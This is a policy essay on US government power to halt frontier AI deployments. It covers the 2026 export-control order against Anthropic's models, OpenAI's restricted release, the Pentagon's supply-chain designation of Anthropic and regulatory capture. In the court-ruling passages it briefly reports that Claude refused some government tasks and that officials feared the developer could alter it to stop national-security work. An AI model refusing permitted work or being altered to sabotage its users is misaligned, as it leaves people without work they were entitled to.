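Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. Trump brought Lutnick further into the talks because Lutnick was responsible for export policy, Politico reported in *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). Meetings with CAISI researchers at the Commerce Department ended on Monday 15 June without an agreement.

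Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The company says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Access then returned in stages:

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Project Glasswing partners |
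| 12 June, evening | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government-approved list |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The list was in an annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms, which also let foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic use the model again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls. Published counts of how long the stoppage lasted differ because the controls were withdrawn 18 days after the order, but Fable returned 19 days after it.

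Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* reports. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists the other terms he described: Anthropic would coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 would stay confined to approved US organisations. Lutnick said in a public post the same day, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that neither model needed a licence any longer. The limit on Mythos therefore seems to rest on a private agreement instead of a legal requirement. Anthropic would have found it hard to refuse, since BIS could send another letter as quickly as it had sent the first.

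Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with staff to help them test. It said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic presents these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, and some of them clearly are. It also asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

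### OpenAI's turn

On 24 June, while Fable was still offline, Lutnick discussed OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-5.6 with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released it to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. The company called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider availability (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026).

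Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN report on Hiru News. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reports that the government first approved about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on 8 July after further testing by CAISI, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions.

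OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back for twelve days at the government's request, with no order or licence requirement forcing it to. Anthropic had just lost its best product overnight, and OpenAI probably feared the same, but that may not fully explain why it agreed. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Fable went offline, and a company that wants the government as a customer and ally has other reasons to be accommodating.

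### Who chooses the trusted partners?

Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which companies got their most powerful models early. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported on 17 July that the White House had taken over this choice, citing two people familiar with the matter. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, CNBC's source said a new programme called Gold Eagle would have authority to decide which partners got access to new models.

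This would go beyond the executive order, under which the government and developers choose partners together. The order also creates a clearinghouse, which is meant to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CNBC's sources were anonymous, and the White House disputes their account. Still, Lutnick's annex of approved Mythos users and Altman's memo both fit what the sources described.

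The review framework was ready in early August. On 4 August, officials showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the White House had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *SCOOP*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, that open-weight models were exempt for now and that officials were considering whether to include them. The exemption covers the models that a government has most reason to examine before release, since it cannot recall them afterwards.

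*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), by the AI governance consultant De Mooy, lists what outsiders still could not find out: what makes a model "covered", what happens if officials want more than 30 days, who picks the trusted partners, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will be told. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations that had access by early August under unpublished criteria. De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle, and points out that export controls on encryption and computer hardware have long combined public thresholds with secret testing methods. National security can justify hiding how the NSA tests a model, but it is a much weaker reason to hide which abilities trigger a test.

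The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* on the legal site Lawfare.

### Is this de facto licensing?

The day after the shutdown, a person familiar with the events told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." Critics on the right and left soon made the same charge. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argues that the executive order amounted to involuntary preapproval from the start, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner wrote both that article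 and the Lawfare piece, so they should count as one critic's view. In Combs' report, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the government's moves a "power grab."

These critics don't all want the same thing. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. It objects to a power without public rules. Sacks defended the order against Anthropic but objected two weeks later to restricting access more generally. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports his warning that broader restrictions would depart from Trump's strategy for winning the AI race.

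In its defence, the administration says that participation is voluntary and that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing. An official also told Axios in June that other companies' existing models fell below Mythos's level, so most releases would be unaffected. But the official said that any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration first. A month later, a Democratic congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies that don't follow the path in the executive order now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

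An answer like that gives developers good reason to fear releasing without approval, which is one half of de facto licensing. The evidence about developers' behaviour is thinner, because GPT-5.6 is one release by one company with mixed motives. If a developer released a Mythos-level model without consulting anyone and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence against the critics. For now, the label "de facto licensing" fits the most capable American models that developers host themselves, but not open-weight models or the many releases of less capable models.

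### How much one case can settle

The Fable order shows that the government can quickly stop a deployed model. The Commerce Department used one private letter to take down a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Kessler testified that the letter went through no interagency review and did not need one. The order also shows that a developer could not have predicted what would trigger a halt. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards and had announced the release date, but neither step prevented the order.

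No one knows whether the halt prevented any harm. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had heard of no jailbreak leading to a harmful result, but Fable had been public for only three days, and attacks that a shutdown prevents cannot be observed. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models makes a large benefit less likely. The NSA's review might support the opposite conclusion, but outsiders cannot assess it while it is secret.

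The case is also a poor guide to how a halt would work under a statute written for that purpose. Officials used export control law, which is aimed at foreigners, and negotiated the lifting of the order in private. A purpose-written statute could require written findings, a deadline and an appeal. Those steps might have prevented a mistaken order on 12 June, or left a dangerous model online during a legal dispute.

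## Could a government use the power against companies it dislikes?

A government that can halt a model for safety reasons could also halt one because its developer criticised the president or refused a contract, or because the model gives unwelcome answers. No public evidence proves that the US government has halted a model for such reasons. A federal judge has found that the Pentagon used a different security power to punish Anthropic for its views, but an appeals court has since upheld a closely related measure.

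### How a safety power becomes a political one

Vague criteria such as "unacceptable risk" give officials a pretext to stop nearly any frontier model, because every one contains some dangerous knowledge and most can be jailbroken. Secrecy makes the pretext hard to expose. After the June order, Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

An order can seriously harm a company even if a court later strikes it down. Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million a day and officials halt it for no good reason. If the courts take six months to overturn the order, the developer loses about $9 billion. Winning would usually restore its right to sell the model but not the lost revenue. The model may also be out of date by then. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only three months after GPT-5.6.

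A judge can sometimes suspend a government action within weeks while the case continues. Suspending export controls is harder because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a developer has mainly constitutional claims. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the June restrictions, according to Mondaq (2026), while Anthropic itself chose to negotiate. The lawsuit suggests that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts it too strongly when it argues that a company facing an unexplained order "has no way to turn to the courts".

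An official may not need to issue an order, because the threat of one could be enough. In the example above, a developer that saw a 10% chance of a six-month halt would face an expected loss of $900 million. It would save money by accepting any demand that cost less, even one unrelated to safety, such as dropping a lawsuit, giving the army better terms or no longer criticising a bill. Officials can make such a threat with very little effort. Lawyers call this jawboning, the use of informal pressure to get what officials could not lawfully order.

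Such a threat works only if developers believe it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the June order made export controls a standing tool against any company that becomes "inconvenient", under this administration or a later one. The concessions Anthropic is known to have made in June were about security testing, jailbreaks and access to its models, all somewhat related to the government's stated worry. Published accounts do not show officials demanding something unrelated in exchange for allowing a model's release. But a successful private threat would leave little trace, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this has not happened.

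### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best-documented case of alleged retaliation against an AI developer began with a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and made the disagreement public. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created this label to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. It lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using a company's products in defence work.

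The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two lawsuits. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California gave final judgment for the company in the first. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she found the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, shut it out without notice or a hearing, and exceeded its powers under the statute. Anthropic lost a separation-of-powers claim and its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

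Lin relied heavily on timing to determine motive. The whole technical case for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who wrote it after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Michael assumed that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, a claim the government later abandoned. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

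MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Lin also pointed to this proposal, which she thought inconsistent with fearing sabotage. It is strong evidence against the claim that officials feared sabotage, but weaker evidence that they had no security concern at all. A government can think a product essential and its supplier unreliable, and it can respond by either forcing the company to supply the product or excluding it.

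On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court accepted the Pentagon's concern about reliability and found, by two votes to one, "ample support" for the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the statute applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and the first President Bush had nominated the dissenter.

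*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes the rest of the court's reasoning. The court relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, and on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. It excused the lack of a prior hearing because the Iran War began within days of the dispute. It agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm, because the designation followed failed contract talks.

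The courts applied different statutes, and the D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, but the two decisions are hard to reconcile on motive. Lin's account explains more of what happened, because failed talks would justify ending a contract but do not explain a government-wide ban or a technical case that officials wrote afterwards. The D.C. Circuit's reading matters more for future cases, because if the ability to change its product makes a supplier a security risk, almost every company that sells hosted software is one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off the government over unpaid bills would also qualify.

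On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They called "conclusion first and justification later" a sign of pretext, and warned that developers will hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would grant it, because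 it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither designation stopped Anthropic from selling Claude, and the one that survives applies only to defence work. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed that estimate. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November. A smaller developer might have had to give in. The speed of the courts also varied. Lin suspended the actions before her in March, within weeks of the announcement, while the other designation was still in force more than eight months after it took effect.

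### Michael on companies that do not cooperate

Michael, who wrote the memo that Lin rejected, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's task force on AI. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael is responsible for the government's relationship with developers and for how they report incidents. He therefore has considerable influence over how the government treats Anthropic and its rivals.

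On 19 October, Emil Michael discussed export controls in an interview with The Information, a technology news site. Its report, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, presents his remarks as a promise to use the controls on uncooperative companies. In Stan's milder account, an interviewer asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and Michael said they were. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. As an example of the government's resolve, he cited the June order, which he said came within two hours of Anthropic's refusal to pull back a jailbroken model.

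Michael's defence is that the government has a duty to act on serious dangers. He said people could count on the administration to act urgently "should there ever be a real issue", which suggests the threat is reserved for emergencies. He also compared developers who ask for regulation to drunk drivers who want somebody else to stop the car, according to SBS News' *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*. He does not favour government control in general. In September he opposed government ownership stakes in AI companies and rules that apply before release, and said the government should enforce existing law, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

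Michael has openly endorsed export controls as a way to discipline developers. We can only infer from his part in the Pentagon case that he would use them to settle a political dispute. This is hard to judge because "cooperate" could mean fixing a jailbreak or accepting the Pentagon's contract terms. On 4 November, he said the task force would publish all the laws that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two" (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Such a list would help developers only if it also covered when officials would use each power.

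### From dangerous answers to unwelcome ones

Developers can train a model to refuse to explain how to make a pathogen, or add a filter that blocks such answers. They could use much the same methods to stop it criticising a policy. A government that can demand safeguards against pathogens before a release could use that opportunity to ask the developer to block criticism too.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, expects this to happen gradually. Writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, he imagines officials first asking for proof that a model will not help build a cyberweapon, then for proof that it does not produce "outputs we consider harmful", and eventually asking why it disagrees with federal policy. The argument depends mostly on the middle step, because "harmful" can cover both a recipe for nerve gas and a false claim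 about an election.

Loesel's precedent is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services in 2023. He says regulators then began to withhold approval until models fitted "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. China's example shows that a government can use model approval for censorship. It is weaker evidence that a safety review turns into censorship by itself, since those values were already in the 2023 rules and the Chinese state censored the internet long before it registered algorithms.

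American courts would be a much bigger obstacle. Cato argues that the First Amendment protects much of what people express by building and using AI, and an open demand for friendlier political answers would probably fail in court. A quiet request during a safety review would be harder to challenge. Cato worries that no current statute limits the government to the riskiest uses, so a president of either party could punish a developer for a model that is "too woke" or for one that spreads what officials call misinformation.

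The federal government has already shown some interest in models' politics. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. Cato reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. There is a clear consumer-protection case for this, because a company that advertises a neutral model and sells a slanted one has misled its customers. But officials would have to decide what neutral means, and they could call an answer biased because they disagree with it.

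Neither policy gives the government power to halt a model. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so the same agency would be examining both a developer's safety practices and the politics of its model's output. Cato describes the two efforts as running in parallel and offers no evidence that the FTC has used one to gain leverage in the other.

### What tariff exemptions suggest about official discretion

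Showing whether officials with wide discretion generally favour their friends takes evidence from more than one company, and a study of US tariffs provides some. From 2018 the first Trump administration put tariffs on many Chinese goods, and importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues in the Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis, compared the outcomes of about 7,000 applications from listed companies with those companies' campaign donations.

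Officials approved about 15% of applications. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's donations to Republicans was associated with an approval chance about four percentage points higher, while the same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a chance more than three points lower. Each difference was around a quarter of the overall approval rate. The office had published criteria, such as whether importers could get the product outside China, but these alone did not prevent the pattern.

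The study is observational, and donors may differ from other companies in ways that affect their applications. Companies that gave to Republicans might, for example, hire better lawyers. But that would not easily explain why companies that gave to Democrats were less likely to succeed, so the result looks like punishment as well as reward.

The size of the effect in tariff exemptions is a poor guide to its size in halts. Officials handled thousands of exemption requests with little public attention, whereas halting a well-known model would get heavy press coverage, which may make officials more careful. But bias in halts would be harder to detect, because halts will be rare. Fotak and colleagues could detect bias in exemptions because they had thousands of decisions to compare. Their evidence covers one administration and supports only the modest conclusion that political favour can influence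 a decision that is supposed to be technical.

### Would refusing the power prevent the abuse?

Supporters of halt authority reply that governments already hold similar powers over other industries. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, and bank regulators can close a bank. Drug companies and airlines still criticise the government and lobby against it. This is a good answer to the claim that governments will inevitably use any halt power for political ends.

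Experience with drug and aircraft regulation is less reassuring about vague criteria. An official who rejects a drug for political reasons has to explain away the results of clinical trials, but there is no accepted test for whether a model will escape human control. Drugs and aircraft also don't express opinions, so regulating them provides little evidence about the risk of government pressure on models' political content.

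Established regulators are also subject to political interference. In December 2011, the US health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), a federal judge found her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. The FDA's scientific record made the interference visible, but the ruling came sixteen months after her decision, which would be several product cycles for a frontier model.

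Another reply is that officials keep their informal power whether or not Congress passes a law. The Commerce Department took Fable offline ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licensing. Loesel wanted the government to rely on voluntary testing by CAISI because it requires no coercive power, but Anthropic had taken part in such testing since 2024 and still received the order. So the danger of abuse is a poor reason to leave the law as it is.

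This reply works only if a new statute limits the older powers. If Congress created a careful halt procedure but left export controls unchanged, officials with a weak case could ignore the procedure and send another export-control letter. A new law could also make halts seem routine, which would make a politically motivated one easier to defend.

Officials can also abuse the power through favouritism, by letting a friendly company release a model they would have stopped if a critic had built it. An unnamed industry source told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that the June order had "a flavor of picking winners and losers". A later case involving chips shows how this might happen. In November 2026 Trump pushed for Jensen Huang's return as head of Nvidia while questions remained about whether Huang had, knowingly or not, helped China obtain advanced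 chips, according to The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China*. Trump said the country had to "protect people that come up with these unbelievable ideas". It is speculation that he would protect a dangerous model in the same way, and his administration had tightened its chip rules days before Huang's return. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that the new rule required data centres in five countries to get a licence before giving Chinese customers access to advanced American chips.

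Officials might let a company they favour release a dangerous model. This is a serious objection to how they might use the power to halt deployments, but a weaker argument against granting it, because without the power that model would reach the public anyway, and so would everyone else's. Official approval could add to the harm by persuading customers that the model is safe, while a competitor with a safer model waits for permission. Courts are also much less help against favouritism than against a punitive halt, because a developer can sue over an order that stops its model, but American judges rarely review an agency's decision to leave a company alone.

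## Could the largest developers capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. A captured agency could stop smaller competitors from deploying their models, or it could be so lenient with large developers that it never stopped theirs. The evidence so far gives more reason to worry about leniency, although critics of AI regulation usually warn about blocked competitors.

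### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic account of why regulation might help the regulated. It argues that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now closely associate it with the idea.

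Stigler argued that an industry with political power has reason to prefer limits on entry to subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains for existing firms. His example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The power to stop AI deployments is also a power over entry, because an agency that can refuse a release can decide who competes.

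Stigler's rule is too sweeping, and he "overclaims", according to a critique in ProMarket. Some of his own evidence shows that small firms benefited from politics. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily oil input, while the largest could import only 3.8%.

Safety rules can hurt small firms even when nobody has captured the regulator. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market.

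Later researchers widened the theory to include regulators that do too little. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Under this definition, Anthropic's support for a halt power is not evidence of capture unless the resulting rule goes against the public interest.

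### How developers could influence an AI regulator

An agency deciding whether to halt a model has to judge a system that its developer has studied for months. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. Advice from academics would only partly reduce the risk. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. That could include a small grant many years ago, so it probably overstates their present dependence, but an agency that wanted advisers with no industry ties at all would have few to choose from.

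Officials may also be reluctant to offend a developer they expect to work for later. Wei and colleagues give the example of Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He later joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. One expert they interviewed expected more such moves once agencies began to enforce AI rules, because a company's survival could depend on how an agency interpreted a single line. A ban on moves between government and developers would also prevent agencies from hiring from laboratories, and they would then struggle to understand the laboratories' models.

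Independent evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest if the developer pays them. The framework that accompanied Amodei's June essay would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, which would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Publication would make a careless review easier to spot. But few firms build frontier models, so an evaluator might have only five clients of equal size and would lose a fifth of its income if one left. It could try to keep a client without lying, by choosing easier tests or describing an ambiguous result mildly. An agency could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluator itself and paying it from a fee on all developers, although evaluators might still hope for other work from the companies they test.

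Developers can also influence the rules before an agency applies them. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies' voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, set the agenda for regulation. In Europe, companies helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose models. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) say in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. Some industry involvement is unavoidable, because officials need to know which tests are feasible. That involvement is harder to defend when others cannot see the result, as with the testing framework that the White House showed to developers but did not publish.

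### What research on AI policy has found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI, and coded the transcripts.

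In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Experts named advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those were sceptical. One said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true.

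Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about its influence. The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. More importantly for halt authority, no agency in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so interviewees could describe lobbying over proposed laws but not how developers would treat an agency able to take their products offline.

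Birhane and colleagues have since searched for signs of capture in 100 news articles, most of them published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms. The most common kinds were trying to shape public debate, for instance by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and avoiding existing laws or disputing how to interpret them. These results also suggest weak oversight, but Birhane and colleagues caution that they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their count depends on what journalists chose to report and includes arguments that a company could sincerely believe.

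### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented warning comes from aviation, whose regulation Amodei wants to copy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know it existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames Boeing's design and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which the staff considered captured. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the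 rules.

The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the agency's behalf. In 2013 one of these representatives at Boeing agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA. In a Boeing simulator test, the company's own pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test with the FAA, and the rules did not require it to.

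The FAA lacked important facts when it certified the aircraft, but its managers had also overruled their own safety experts on other Boeing designs at the company's request. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA employees who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much certification work to industry.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew far more. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the aircraft pushed its nose down. In December it estimated in a risk analysis that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. It still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software. The House committee said in preliminary findings, quoted by Good Morning America, that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety". The FAA grounded the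 aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, by which time China, the EU and Canada had already grounded it.

Capture may not explain the whole delay. Grounding a new fleet after one crash would have been very expensive, and investigators were still working out what had happened. But throughout those months, the FAA had the legal power to ground the MAX, and it had its own estimate that people would die.

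Investigators wanted the FAA to take more direct responsibility for certification, according to HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max*. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf. The FAA can still delegate certification work to manufacturers, but the act limits this for critical systems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. It acted much faster this time, but its oversight of Boeing's manufacturing had not prevented the failure.

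### What this means for copying aviation

The 737 MAX case shows that the power to halt a product is not enough if the agency depends on the manufacturer for its facts or is reluctant to act on them. It does not show that aviation regulation is a bad model. The House committee also describes significant advances in aviation safety over the previous two decades, when the FAA was already delegating work to manufacturers.

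An AI regulator would probably begin in a weaker position than the FAA. The FAA had decades of experience and established tests, and two similar crashes left little doubt that something was wrong. An AI agency would have fewer experts, and the signs of danger could be much more ambiguous. Amodei's outside evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's representatives, who were company employees. But evaluators can review only what they see, so legislators who model AI rules on aviation's should include the disclosure duty that Congress added after the crashes. Developers should have to report a test like Boeing's ten-second simulation to the agency whether or not they think it matters.

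Foreign regulators provided a useful check in 2019 because they could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the United States. The European Commission could similarly stop deployments of American AI models, but only within Europe, which would not help much if a model were dangerous wherever it ran.

### The allegations about Nvidia and the Commerce Department

In November 2026 the New York Times raised questions about industry influence at BIS, the bureau that had ordered the halt of Fable 5. The allegations concern chip exports, and nobody has proved that Nvidia received improper favours. BIS agents had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, since 2024. They suspected it of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China.

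NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* summarises the Times' account. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators to ask for information about the case, and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorised the contact. The investigators refused to meet him. According to International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe*, some were alarmed because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the investigation. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work, and took over the case. Other agencies had proposed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have imposed extra licensing requirements on exports to it. Commerce did not list the company until 23 November 2026, two weeks after the Times published its story.

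House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. When investigators forwarded Teter's email to Kessler, he told them to handle the case by the book, and NDTV Profit reports no evidence that he ordered them to share information or change their findings. In a joint statement described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list* quotes the statement's praise for Lutnick's department.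 Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance, and Megaspeed denies making illegal transfers.

The joint statement also says Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, two months before Teter's email. This weakens the simplest accusation, that Nvidia stepped in to protect a customer, although the company would still have wanted to know whether it was under investigation itself. The delay over the Entity List is harder to explain. Officials sometimes hold back public measures to avoid alerting the target of a criminal case, but Megaspeed already knew about this case because agents had interviewed one of its executives during the June inspection.

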